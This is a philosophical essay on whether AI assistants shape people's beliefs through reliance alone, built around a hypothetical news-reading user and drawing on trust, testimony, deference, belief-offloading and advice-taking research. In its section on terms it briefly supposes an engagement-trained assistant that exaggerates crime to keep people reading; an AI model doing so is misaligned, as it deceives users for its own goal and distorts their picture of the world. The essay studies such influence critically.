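# Can AI Shape What People Perceive and Believe Through Reliance Alone?

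## The question and its terms

People get most of what they know about the world from sources they can't check for themselves, such as teachers, newspapers, doctors and maps. AI systems are now among these sources. Some, like ChatGPT, answer questions in ordinary language, while others do one narrow job, such as marking suspicious spots on a medical scan. Anyone who depends on a source takes on some of its emphases and gaps along with its facts. Whether AI systems shape perception and belief in this way, through reliance alone, is largely a question for experiments on how people take advice and use automated aids. The further question of whether such influence is really free of deception and manipulation is philosophical.

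Suppose Ana asks an AI assistant each morning what happened in her town the day before. Every statement in the answers is true, and neither the assistant nor the company that runs it aims to shape her views. But the answers mention crime more often than council votes because the assistant's sources do. After a year, Ana thinks crime is the town's main problem, though she never asked what the main problem was and the answers never named one.

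The story is meant to show how she came to think that crime is the worst thing about the town. It leaves open whether she is right. She may be, or the bigger problem may be that the council spent the year cutting back the bus service.

Ana is not a typical news reader, at least not yet. The Reuters Institute's international survey, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), found that 10% of respondents used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% called them their main source. Of those who used them for news, 35% asked for the latest news, as Ana does, and 42% asked follow-up questions. Pew Research Center's *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results* (2026) also found that 1% named chatbots as their main source, compared with 29% for television. So most people who consult an assistant have other sources that might offset its emphases, and Ana, who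 has none, is an extreme case. She does resemble many other users in trusting what she reads there. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trust the news they get from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users, though a survey like this can't show whether people use chatbots because they trust them or come to trust them through use.

### The terms, applied to Ana

*Influence* means any difference a source makes to what someone notices, judges or believes, whether or not anyone intends it. The term doesn't imply wrongdoing. A weather forecast influences people in this sense, and so does Ana's assistant if its answers are part of the reason she ranks crime first.

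*Perception* has two senses, and evidence about one isn't automatically evidence about the other. In the narrow sense it means *perceptual judgement*, which is a report of what someone sees or hears, such as which way a cloud of dots is moving or whether a scan shows a lesion. Suppose Ana had a doorbell camera that labels its clips, and the label "person" led her to report a figure in a grainy clip where she would otherwise have reported a shadow. The label would have affected her perceptual judgement. In the wide sense, perception means someone's *picture of the world*, meaning what they notice, believe and take to be important. Ana's view of the town's problems has changed in this wide sense, though she hasn't seen any more burglaries than she used to.

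*Reliance* is acting or judging on the supposition that a source will work or be right. Ana supposes two things when she puts her phone down. One is that the items in the answer are true, and they are. The other, which she has probably never put into words, is that the answer covers what mattered in town yesterday. It's this supposition about coverage that carries her from a year of true items to a view about the town. (Trust is reliance plus something further, perhaps an expectation of goodwill; theories differ on what.)

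*Persuasion* is trying to change someone's mind with arguments, evidence or appeals. The assistant would be persuading Ana if it gave her burglary figures as a reason to rank crime first. *Deception* is causing a false belief on purpose. The assistant would be deceiving Ana if it left out the council votes so that she would think the council had done nothing. Writers on AI often use the word more loosely, for a system that causes false beliefs because doing so serves its goal. In this looser sense, an assistant shaped by training to keep people reading would be deceptive if it exaggerated crime because exaggeration kept them reading, even if it had nothing like a human intention. Ana's assistant does not persuade or deceive her in any of these senses.

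*Manipulation* is harder to define. Philosophers usually treat it as influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, and most people who use the word mean it as a criticism. But a great deal of influence fits that description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) gives the example of dressing up for a job interview, which sways the interviewer without giving much of a reason and which hardly anyone would call manipulative. A definition therefore has to pick out only some of this influence, and philosophers disagree about which.

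The choice of definition affects whether Ana's case counts as manipulation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts often describe manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without the person's full awareness or understanding. Ana doesn't know that the mix of stories is influencing her, but her belief serves no goal, so her case doesn't fit this description. It could still count as manipulation under a definition that doesn't require a goal.

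### What makes a case reliance-only

A *reliance-only case* is one that meets three conditions:

1. The source gives the person nothing false or misleading.
2. The source has no aim for the person's views, and nobody acting through it has one either.
3. The source affects the person's views only because the person relies on it.

Ana's assistant meets the first condition if each item is judged separately, but whether its answers meet it as a whole is open to argument. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, in discussing strategic influence, that selective disclosure can change what a person decides even when every disclosed fact is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article raises a similar worry that even purely informational nudges (small changes in presentation that push people towards a better choice) might manipulate through the selection of which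 information to present. Ana's assistant has no strategy, but if she reasonably takes each answer as a fair sample of the town's day, someone could still call a lopsided sample misleading. On that broad reading, Ana's case fails the first condition, and so would the case of nearly everyone who reads a newspaper. The example therefore needs a narrower reading, which requires only that no item is false and no item's wording suggests anything false.

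The same condition excludes unintentional errors. If software labels a shadow as a person, the label is false even though no one meant to deceive. An experiment that gives people wrong labels can measure how heavily they rely on a source, and may be the best way to do so, but it isn't a reliance-only case.

The second condition is easy to stipulate but hard to verify. A selection can be lopsided without anyone wanting it to be. According to *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), what an AI agent contributes to knowledge depends heavily on the data it can reach, how it distributes its attention and what it retrieves, and the local sources that Ana's assistant retrieves happen to be full of crime. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a different case, in which an algorithm tries out content and layouts on users and keeps whatever raises some target, such as time spent on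 the platform. If Ana's assistant worked like that, and crime held her attention, it would have a target for her behaviour but none for her opinions. Ana's assistant has no such target, but an outsider would struggle to establish the same of a real product, because the way current models weigh and summarise conflicting sources remains largely opaque, as the same paper notes.

The third condition rules out the other ways a source can influence someone, such as arguments, flattery, and a confident or sympathetic manner. Repetition alone might also count. If reading the word "burglary" every morning made crime come to mind more easily, it could do so even for a reader who did not trust the assistant at all.

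### The counterfactual test

If Ana's picture of the town was shaped by her reliance on the assistant, it would be different had she not relied on the assistant or had the assistant selected differently. Giving her a year of answers heavy on council votes, with her reliance unchanged, would show whether the selection mattered. Giving her the same crime-heavy answers while she regarded them as an unreliable curiosity would show whether they influenced her because she relied on them. If she still came to rank crime first, repetition or something like it would be the better explanation.

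The test can miss the assistant's influence when a backup cause would have produced the same belief. Suppose that without the assistant Ana would have read the local paper, which carries the same proportion of crime. She would have ended up with the same belief, so removing the assistant seems to make no difference, even though her actual belief came from it. Philosophers who work on causation know this problem well. Part of the remedy is to specify what replaces the assistant in the comparison. Ana could read nothing, read the paper or sit through council meetings, and the assistant may have no influence relative to one of these baselines but some influence relative to the others.

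Another remedy is a weaker requirement. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) defines *belief offloading* as leaving it to an outside resource to form, maintain or revise a belief, and sets three conditions. Under the dependence condition, the system's framing, synthesis or recommendation must be a non-trivial cause of the person's adopting the belief. It need not be the only possible cause, so having a newspaper in reserve doesn't rule out dependence. The person must also reason from the belief or act on it, as Ana would if she voted for the candidate who promised more police patrols. Finally, the belief must keep guiding the person's thoughts and actions well after the conversations that produced it.

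Ana is a borderline case under this definition. Guingrich and colleagues contrast offloading with delegation, in which a person hands over the research but makes the final judgment. Ana would surely describe herself as delegating, since she asks for the news and draws her own conclusions. But they also allow for unintended offloading through defaults, rankings and framing, and they count it as dependence when a system's framing determines which considerations a person finds salient, which fairly describes Ana's year. They add that a person can meet the dependence condition while feeling entirely autonomous, because the condition concerns where a belief came from, not whether she notices its origin. So asking Ana won't settle whether the assistant influenced her. Their paper is a conceptual framework and contains no measurements of how often any of this happens.

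More checking wouldn't necessarily help Ana either. Across 27 markets, the Reuters Institute found that 4% of all respondents say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. Only 9% use chatbots for news at all, so roughly four in ten of those users say they check regularly. But if Ana clicked through on a burglary, she would confirm that it happened and still not learn about the council vote that the answer left out. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) describes a related condition in which a user has an answer without having done the work of judging, and argues that it persists even when the system is accurate. Ana does some judging of her own, but better accuracy wouldn't change her situation, because the answers contain no errors.

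### Three questions and the usual answers

The title question runs together three questions that call for different kinds of evidence:

- Does reliance change what people perceive? This is empirical, and it needs separate answers for perceptual judgement and for a person's picture of the world.
- Does anyone exert that change? "Shape" is a verb that wants a subject, and it's not obvious that an assistant with no aims, answering a question Ana chose to ask, is doing anything to her.
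- Is the change free of deception and manipulation? Here the facts about Ana could all be agreed and the dispute would carry on, because it turns on what the words mean and on what people object to when they use them.

One common answer to the whole question is that AI can, just as any teacher or newspaper can. Pupils pick up their teacher's sense of which wars mattered, and nobody accuses an honest teacher of manipulation for that. Guingrich and colleagues accept that chatbots continue the influence of books, media and search engines, but they think chatbots differ in being conversational and in fitting their answers to each user.

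Others answer no, because influence of this kind is already manipulation. Some of them point out that it goes unnoticed. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, define manipulation as hidden influence. Others point to carelessness. The philosopher Michael Klenk defines manipulation as influence by someone who disregards whether their method reveals reasons to the person influenced. On an account like his, the assistant may be manipulative even though it has no aim for Ana's views.

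Another argument for answering no, unrelated to manipulation, is that reliance is the user's own act. Ana asked, read and drew the inference, so on this view she made the change herself, using a source that exerted no influence on her.

The last position is that reliance may never work alone, because a real assistant's manner may also influence people. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* observes that assistants can sound confident, warm and empathetic whether or not they have shown any competence, and that these signals can encourage people to delegate without giving them evidence that they should. If Ana relied on the assistant partly because of its pleasant tone, then the tone helped to form her picture of the town, and her case does not fully meet the three conditions.

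## What it is to rely on a source

People who rely on a source differ in how much of the work they still do themselves. One driver follows a satnav but still reads the street signs. Another has stopped reading them, and a third couldn't find the way home without the satnav. Philosophers have separate accounts of these kinds of reliance, most of them written with human sources in mind, and it isn't obvious which account fits Ana and her assistant.

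### Reliance and trust

Immanuel Kant kept such regular hours that his neighbours used him as a clock. Annette Baier (1986) points out in *Trust and Antitrust* that if he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. They had only stopped keeping time for themselves, and they expected nothing of Kant, who had promised them nothing.

Baier defines trust as reliance on another person's good will. Parents who trust a babysitter stop guarding the child themselves and give the sitter some discretion over how to do it, but a sitter who repaints the nursery purple has gone beyond what they entrusted to him. Reliance can outlast trust. Customers who learn that someone has poisoned food at the local shop may have nowhere else to buy it, so they rely on the shop as much as before. They are now suspicious, but they keep shopping there because they count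 on the new security guards or the shopkeeper's wish for profit.

The usual way to tell trust from reliance is by how people react when the trust or reliance fails. Richard Holton, in a 1994 paper on deciding to trust, holds that trusting someone means relying on them from a stance in which praise, blame and feelings of betrayal are appropriate. It doesn't require believing that they will do what they are relied on to do. Someone about to fall backwards in a trust fall, for example, can decide to trust her colleagues to catch her without knowing whether they will. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* objects that philosophers since Baier have overemphasized betrayal, because Baier also allowed for cases in which the trusted person merely lets someone down.

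On these accounts, Ana relies on the assistant but doesn't trust it, since it has no good will towards her. Karen Jones held that we can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial" (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*). Her view allows for trusting an AI with a will of its own, though it's hard to say what would show that a chatbot had one. Either way, Ana's reliance could be reasonable. Pettit (2004) notes that people rationally rely on drivers, doctors and police officers without treating them as trustworthy in any richer sense.

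C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, thinks this picture leaves out an attitude of not questioning. Nguyen lost that attitude towards other drivers after one swerved across a narrow road and hit Nguyen's car head-on. Nguyen thought no worse of their intentions and had to rely on them just as much, but could no longer stop watching them. To trust a source on some subject, in Nguyen's sense, is to have this unquestioning attitude towards what it provides on the subject. The attitude combines a disposition to accept what the source provides with a further disposition to turn away doubts about accepting it. Both come in degrees, and both can survive an occasional mistake. Someone may catch a friend in an error about one film and still believe everything else the friend says about cinema.

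People can take this attitude to objects. A novice climber and an experienced one both rely completely on the rope halfway up a wall, but the novice worries about it the whole time and the experienced climber doesn't think about it. Nguyen's examples also include calendars and Google Search, whose ranking can direct a user's attention almost as if it were part of the user's own thinking. The calendar example seems to me the closest to Ana. Nguyen goes where the calendar's alerts direct, and also takes the absence of an alert to mean that there is nowhere to be. If Ana trusts her assistant in this way, she will take a morning with no council news to mean that the council did nothing much, because she has stopped asking what might be missing.

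Someone can also trust a source in this sense while holding a low opinion of it. Nguyen imagines a memory researcher who doubts that human memory is reliable, her own included. She still trusts her memory, because she never questions what she remembers eating for breakfast. Likewise, Ana could say in a survey that chatbots often get things wrong and yet accept every answer she receives. So when the Reuters Institute asks people whether they trust chatbot news, their replies may not reliably indicate how they treat a particular answer.

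Many philosophers find it odd to speak of trusting a rope. Nguyen considers one possible response, drawn from earlier work by Sanford Goldberg, that anyone who feels betrayed by a phone really has a grievance against the people who made it. Nguyen answers that a climber deciding whether to rely on an old rope wants to know about that rope and its history, whatever the manufacturer intended, and that the makers of machine-learning systems often don't understand how those systems work. On Nguyen's view, people feel betrayed because they have built the thing into their own functioning, so its failure resembles the failure of their own memory or hands. This explanation is more speculative than the observation it explains, and Nguyen claims only modest confidence in the details. For Ana's case, it is enough that people do stop questioning their tools, whether or not "trust" is the right word,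 and that whatever the tool then delivers goes straight into what they believe and do. A popular version of the argument in the New Statesman (2021), which uses the example of a couple's shared online shopping list, describes this arrangement as both enormously efficient and dangerous.

### Believing what one cannot check

Someone who does not question a source may still be able to check it, as Ana could by ringing the council. But she could not check many beliefs this way, because she would not understand the evidence even if she had it. If the assistant passes on a laboratory's finding that the tap water is safe, she has some evidence about laboratories but none about the water.

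John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that a person can have good reason to believe something without holding the evidence for it. If Ana has good reason to think that the chemists have good reason to believe the water is safe, then she has good reason to believe it too, even though she couldn't state their reasons. Hardwig drew the uncomfortable conclusion that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself.

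The objection is that a thinker who believes on these terms has given up her intellectual autonomy. On this view, she can't see what supports her conclusion and can't tell if that support disappears. Hardwig replied that someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, so it would be strange to demand this in the name of reason. Nguyen compares this kind of belief to memory. A person who worked through a long argument last year usually remembers the conclusion but has forgotten most of the steps, so anyone who refuses to believe without the evidence in view must also give up most of what they once worked out for themselves. The comparison is imperfect because the person once had the forgotten reasons herself, but it shows that a belief can be reasonable even when the believer doesn't have its support in view.

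A person may have no starting point from which to check everything. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, argues that a basic form of trust comes before the ability to form justified beliefs about the world, and that people can place this trust in their own faculties and in artefacts as well as in other people.

The objector can still insist that the person needs good reasons for relying on this source for this question. Dina Babushkina's *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe* gives an example of how easily those reasons can fall short. Someone must decide whether to take an animal home as a pet. She can't see it and has only an image classifier's estimate of the probability that it's a dog. The classifier has a high reported success rate. She doesn't know that the wolves in its training pictures all stood in snow, and that it identifies wolves by the snowy background. The success rate is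 accurate for pictures composed like those but may mean very little for a wolf on grass. She has followed Hardwig's principle as well as she could, but her evidence of the classifier's reliability was about other pictures.

Ana's belief that crime is the town's main problem may also fail Hardwig's requirement that someone have the reasons for it. Chemists have the reasons for the belief about the tap water, but no reporter or editor ever compared crime with the buses and concluded that crime was the bigger problem. Ana drew that conclusion herself from the proportion of stories about each.

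### Letting the source's verdict replace one's own

So far the person has had no reasons of her own. Often she does have some, and she has to decide what to do with them when an authority gives a verdict. Linda Zagzebski argues in her *pre-emption thesis* that once someone recognises an authority on a question, the authority's verdict should replace her own reasons for and against, rather than be weighed alongside them. She may still remember her reasons, but she no longer uses them to decide what to believe.

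The main argument for deferring completely to a source is based on track records. Suppose a system that reads scans is right about 90 times in 100, and a radiologist about 80. Each scan either shows a lesion or doesn't, so whenever the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. If the radiologist always adopts the system's verdict, she will be right about 90 times. If she instead settles their disagreements by tossing a coin, she will be right about 85 times. So she does best by giving her own verdict no weight.

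She could do better than 90 if she can sometimes tell whether she or the system is mistaken. For example, she might know that a patient has a scar from an operation that the system has no record of, and override the verdict in that case and a few like it. Critics of pre-emption, among them Jennifer Lackey and Katherine Dormandy, therefore hold the *total evidence view*, on which a person should treat an authority's verdict as one more piece of evidence, usually a weighty one, and add it to whatever else she knows. Much of the disagreement is about whether ordinary people are good at spotting the cases where they should override an authority, since a layperson who wrongly thinks she is good at it will score below the system.

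Benjamin Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) applies the dispute to AI and sides with the critics. He thinks pre-emption becomes riskier when the authority is an AI system, partly because users who know its record will assume it has already taken their own reasons into account. A doctor who drops her reasoning for an opaque verdict also gets no reasons in return. And human authorities tend to reveal their unreliability by hesitating or contradicting themselves, while an AI system, in Lange's view, shows no such signs. These last two points seem truer of a classifier that returns only a label than of a chatbot, which can hedge and will give reasons on request, though those reasons may have had nothing to do with its answer.

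His positive proposal is a rule with exceptions. A user should defer to a system of proven reliability unless one of four things is true:

- the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system;
- there are signs of bias or repeated error;
- a comparably reliable authority disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

When none of these exceptions applies, the user simply defers, so Lange and Zagzebski give the same advice. They could also agree on some of the exceptions. Other defenders of pre-emption, such as Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann, accept that evidence against a source's credibility can cancel its authority, which would cover bias and repeated error. Lange and Zagzebski really differ over the last exception on the list, where the user sets the verdict aside because of something she knows about the question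 itself.

Whether an AI system can be an authority depends on the definition. Some views require an authority to have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for its judgements, which would rule out a scan reader and perhaps every current system. Functional views require only that it be in a much better position than the user to supply reliable information. Lange prefers a functional view, arguing that AI systems intuitively already serve as authorities. Someone who thinks that authorities need beliefs will reply that this assumes the point at issue. Lange still requires a system to show sustained accuracy in its domain, allow continuing checks on its reliability, and give users the means to notice when one of the exceptions applies. He concludes that few current systems qualify, and that narrow medical-imaging tools with rigorous clinical validation come closest.

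Ana's assistant falls far short of this standard. One could score its answers for truth, but nobody keeps a record of how well it picks out what mattered in her town, and it would be hard to say what a correct pick was. More basically, Ana can defer to the assistant only where it has given a verdict. She may defer to it on whether there was a burglary in Mill Street, but it has never given a verdict on the town's main problem, so her belief about that can't be a case of letting its verdict replace her reasons.

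### Does anyone vouch for the answer?

When a neighbour tells Ana about a burglary, he vouches for what he says, and she can hold him responsible if it is false. Philosophers call what she learns this way *testimony*. They disagree about whether an AI system's output can be testimony when nobody vouches for it.

The case against rests on what a speaker does in telling someone something. On the assurance view, a version of which Benjamin McMyler holds, a speaker who testifies voluntarily takes responsibility for the truth of what he says, and a hearer who believes him leaves him to justify it. A chatbot can't take responsibility for anything, and the company that runs it usually warns that answers may contain mistakes, which is roughly the opposite of giving one's word. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors go further in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*,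 arguing that language models learn patterns in language and form no beliefs about what is true. If they are right, Ana should treat an answer as she would a reading from an instrument and ask how accurate the instrument has been. But Guingrich and colleagues list as an open question what belief-like structures, if any, these models contain, so it is unclear how firmly beliefs can be ruled out.

It's doubtful, however, that testimony requires the speaker to believe what they say. In *Learning from Words* (2008), Jennifer Lackey describes a teacher who privately rejects evolution but teaches it accurately because that is her job. Her pupils still learn about evolution from her. By the same reasoning, a system whose statements are reliable could pass on knowledge without believing anything. The example doesn't refute the assurance view, because the teacher is still accountable to the school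 for what she teaches.

Nguyen offers a way to avoid the dispute. Someone crossing dangerous ground can follow a stranger's footsteps without hesitation, even when the stranger doesn't know she is there. He has assured her of nothing, but she trusts him in the sense that she doesn't question where he steps. Nguyen reserves "testimony" for what people tell us and uses "deliverances" for a wider class that also includes what we get from watches and search engines. So Ana could trust a chatbot as unquestioningly as she trusts a friend, whatever we decide to call its output.

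In Ana's case the answer may differ from one part of the output to another. Each burglary story began with a reporter who vouched for it, and the assistant relays it much as a newsreader would, but nobody vouches for the mix of stories. A newspaper's editor decides what goes on the front page and has to deal with complaints about it, whereas the mix in Ana's answers depended on what the assistant happened to retrieve. It is also hard for her to notice that a selection was made. A search engine gives its user a list of documents to compare, while, as Quattrociocchi and his co-authors observe, a generated answer merges the differences between sources into a single text. So even if every item counts as testimony, the mix that changed Ana's picture of the town does not.

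### Belief offloading

The account of belief offloading is more likely to cover this case, because Guingrich and colleagues count framing as a way for a system to produce a belief. They start from ordinary cognitive offloading, such as storing passwords in a file instead of remembering them. In belief offloading, a person hands over to the system the work of forming or maintaining a belief that guides what she does.

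One of their examples is a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries. In one version, it suggests Waitrose, a smart and fairly expensive supermarket. The newcomer goes there, keeps going, and gradually comes to see himself as the sort of person who shops at Waitrose. In the other, it says that Waitrose is nearest but more expensive than ALDI, and he picks ALDI. He offloads the search in both versions, but he also offloads the weighing of price against quality only in the first, where his own values would have led him to choose ALDI. The example is slightly awkward because it's easier to say what the newcomer did than which proposition he came to believe.

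Ana meets the *dependence condition* only in the looser of the paper's two versions. The formal statement is about the system's output concerning the belief in question, and the assistant produced no output to the effect that crime was the town's main problem. The discussion that follows also counts framing, so it covers her case. A strict reader could say that she offloaded a different belief, that the assistant is a good guide to her town, and reached the belief about crime through that one. The paper calls this *non-basic offloading* and gives the similar example of a person who takes over a view about which news sources are reliable and then forms many other beliefs by deferring to those sources.

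Ana meets the *commitment condition* if she acts on her belief, for example by going to Thursday's police forum instead of the consultation about the buses. The *persistence condition* is harder to assess, because the belief must outlast the conversations that produced it and she talks to the assistant every morning. Nobody could tell whether the belief would last without this daily renewal unless she stopped using the assistant for a few months.

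Guingrich and colleagues aren't consistent about how much the last condition, persistence, matters. They say that an interaction counts as belief offloading if and only if it meets all three conditions, and that persistence separates offloading from one-off reliance or deference. Later they write that earlier stages may already qualify under the first two conditions, and that persistence marks the point where offloading becomes stable. In a footnote they describe the whole phenomenon as graded, which reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. If the first two conditions suffice, the newcomer has offloaded a belief by the end of his first trip to Waitrose, and so has almost anyone who acts on a recommendation. Offloading is rarer and more worrying if it requires all three.

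The choice of definition affects what counts as evidence. An experiment could test the looser definition by asking people for their views right after a chat. Testing the strict one requires a follow-up weeks later, after people have stopped using the system. Guingrich and colleagues report neither kind of experiment. They leave for later research the questions of who is most prone to offloading and whether anything measurable predicts that a newly adopted belief will last. I would keep the strict definition, since without persistence the term adds little to "dependence" and "acting on advice".

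### When the tool is part of the thinker

So far, the boundary between Ana and the assistant has seemed clear. Andy Clark and David Chalmers questioned that sort of boundary in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, whereas Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that since the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, he believed the museum was at that address before he looked, and that his belief was partly in the notebook. On this view, Otto still does his own remembering, but on paper.

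If Ana's assistant were part of her mind in the same way, it would be odd to say that it influences her, since people don't usually describe their own memories as influencing them. But the assistant lacks an important feature of Otto's notebook. Clark and Chalmers mention four: the notebook is a constant in Otto's life, he can easily get at the information in it, he accepts that information automatically, and he consciously endorsed it at some time in the past, which is why it's there. Ana's assistant arguably has the first three, and the third is very like Nguyen's unquestioning attitude. It lacks the fourth, because Ana neither wrote the answers nor approved them beforehand. Clark and Chalmers thought it arguable whether past endorsement is necessary. But without that requirement, anything a person can readily look up and would accept could count as something she already believes. Ana would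 then believe most of an encyclopedia, a worry philosophers call *cognitive bloat*. One response, which Nguyen credits to J. Adam Carter and Jesper Kallestrup, is to distinguish what someone could in principle retrieve from what she has actually called to mind.

Suppose, though, that the assistant does count as part of Ana. Outside influences would still reach her, but at a different point. If a stranger changed the address in Otto's notebook, the stranger would be interfering with Otto's beliefs more directly than by lying to him. In Ana's case, the outside influences would be the local websites that the assistant draws on and the company, which could change her memory by changing how the assistant chooses among those websites.

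The rest of the argument does not depend on a view this strong. Nguyen explicitly does not assume it and relies on the more modest claim that people can build outside objects into how they think and act. The counterfactual test does not depend on it either, because the result is the same wherever the boundary of Ana's mind lies.

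## How far a trusted source moves a belief

Philosophers' accounts of reliance describe Ana's attitude towards her assistant, but not how much that attitude changes her beliefs. A few simple models describe the size of this change. In each, a person's views shift because she relies on a source, even if the source has no aim, makes no argument and says nothing false.

### Weighing a source against one's own guess

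Suppose someone asks Ana what percentage of her neighbours worry about crime more than anything else. She has a guess, and the assistant gives her a figure. In the simplest model, her final answer is a weighted average of the two:

final judgement = (1 − *a*) × own judgement + *a* × source's answer

The weight *a* runs from 0, where Ana ignores the assistant, to 1, where she adopts its figure. Suppose the true percentage is 40, Ana's own guess is 30 and *a* is 0.6. If the assistant answers 40, she ends up at 36, and if it answers 50, she ends up at 42. The assistant's 10-point error moves her judgement by 6 points, and it would do so whatever her own guess was.

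A wrong answer fails the first condition for a reliance-only case, but the same arithmetic applies to true answers. Two properly run polls of the town might find 40% and 50%, and the assistant could accurately report either. Ana's estimate would differ by 6 points depending on which poll the assistant happened to retrieve.

Psychologists measure *a* with a set-up called the judge–adviser system. A participant, the judge, estimates some quantity, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an adviser's estimate and may revise her own. The weight is the distance she moved divided by the distance between her first estimate and the advice:

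*a* = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

In a hypothetical example, a judge first estimates 800 km, then sees advice of 1,000 km and settles on 880 km. The judge has given the advice a weight of 0.4, moving 80 km of the 200 km toward it.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people who received advice moved 32% of the way towards it when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. The recipients' age, gender and culture made no detectable difference. Moving 50% of the way is best when recipient and adviser are equally accurate and err independently, so people in these experiments generally relied on advice too little.

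Different individual responses can produce the same average weight. An average of 0.4 could come from ten people who each move 40% of the way to the advice, or from four who adopt it fully and six who ignore it. In the second case, four people take on all of the source's error. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues separated these responses in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, using data from 49 judge–adviser studies. Compromise was the most common response and full adoption was fairly rare, though in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

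How much weight people appear to give AI advice depends on the method of averaging. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) reports an experiment in which 69 participants played city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a grant. The researchers wrote the advice beforehand and only labelled it as coming from a municipal AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. Fitting a single weight to all the rounds with a given source produced 0.65 for the municipal system and 0.55 for each of the other two. Averaging the participants' individual weights produced 0.38 for the municipal system, 0.41 for the personal assistant and 0.44 for the human expert. The first method gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the initial forecast, so people may have moved proportionally further when the gap was large.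 All participants also received advice from the sources in the same order, with a different task for each source. The experiment therefore can't show that people give AI more weight than humans, though it suggests that 0.6 is a high but realistic value for Ana.

The same paper models where the weight comes from by treating Ana's guess and the assistant's figure as two noisy measurements of the same quantity. Let *r* be the variance of her error divided by the variance of the assistant's. The best weighted average then gives the assistant a weight of *r*/(1 + *r*), so a weight of 0.6 means that *r* is 1.5. These are the variances as Ana perceives them, so if the assistant got worse without her noticing, she would still give it a weight of 0.6.

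People can trust a source more without being moved by it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated AI advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, yet people donated about the same amount whether an AI, a human or nobody had advised them. Donations depend partly on how generous someone is, which may make them harder to shift than distance estimates.

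### What remains when the source is gone

In the weighting model Ana's own guess never changes, so the influence ends as soon as she stops asking. A learning model lets the guess itself move. Each time she sees the source's answer, her unaided judgement closes a fraction α of the gap:

new own judgement = old own judgement + α × (source's answer − old own judgement)

After *n* encounters, Ana has closed 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ of the original gap. With an illustrative α of 0.02, small enough for her to miss any single step, 30 daily encounters close about 45% of the gap (1 − 0.98³⁰). If she began with the right figure and the assistant's answers run 10 points too high, her own estimate is now about 4.5 points too high, even when she isn't using the assistant.

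This assumes that nothing else corrects her. Suppose she also learns from the town itself, which closes a fraction β of the gap between her judgement and the truth each day. Her error then settles at α/(α + β) of the source's error, which is half if the two fractions are equal and a fifth if β is four times α. Ana would notice cuts to the bus service at the bus stop, but she has hardly any way to observe the burglary rate herself.

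The usual measure of advice-taking starts from a person's first estimate, so it misses any learning from earlier advice that has already shifted that estimate. *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) examined these first estimates. In one experiment, 189 students estimated distances between European capitals, some with advice and some without. Final estimates were off by an average of 71% without advice and 43% with it. But the advised students' first estimates, made before they saw advice on the distance in question, were already off by only 47%. About 83% of the benefit therefore came from what they had learned on earlier distances.

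Here learning made people more accurate, because the advisers were better than the judges. It's less clear that people absorb errors as readily. In a second experiment, students guessed the weights of objects such as a hammer, with advice from the best, the middle or the worst of 61 earlier participants. The best and the middle adviser improved the students' unaided guesses. The worst adviser's estimates were off by 523% on average, but students who saw them did not do significantly worse than students without advice. However, these students knew their adviser ranked last, so they had good reason not to rely on the advice. People without such a warning may do worse. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) found that people's perceptual judgements drifted towards those of a biased AI system, even when they made them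 before seeing its answer.

### When relying is rational

It might seem that only careless people are open to this kind of influence. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, suggests otherwise. Suppose Ana thinks it as likely as not that the bakery in Mill Street has closed. The assistant, which has been right about 90% of such questions, tells her that it has. She should now be 90% sure. Then the assistant's accuracy falls to 70%, perhaps because a newspaper it drew on has shut, and she has no sign of this. The next time such a question comes up, she will again go from 0.5 to 0.9, where only 0.7 is warranted. She expects 10 wrong answers in 100 and gets 30. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

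She has reasoned correctly from what she knows, but she is surer of the answer than she should be, even when it is true. Her overconfidence is greater when the answer is surprising. If she had initially given the answer a probability of 0.1, the source's old accuracy would have justified raising it to 0.5, and the new accuracy to only about 0.2.

People are much better at noticing that a source is bad when they find out the right answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave participants hard questions about subjects such as physics and probability, and had them discuss some of these with an AI assistant. One version of the assistant always argued for the correct answer, and another always argued for a wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable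 assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, they followed the reliable assistant 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. Because the assistants argued for their answers, these percentages reflect the effect of the arguments as well as reliance. But a good record didn't increase the influence of conversations significantly more than that of one-line statements of an answer, which suggests that people largely learned how far to rely on the source.

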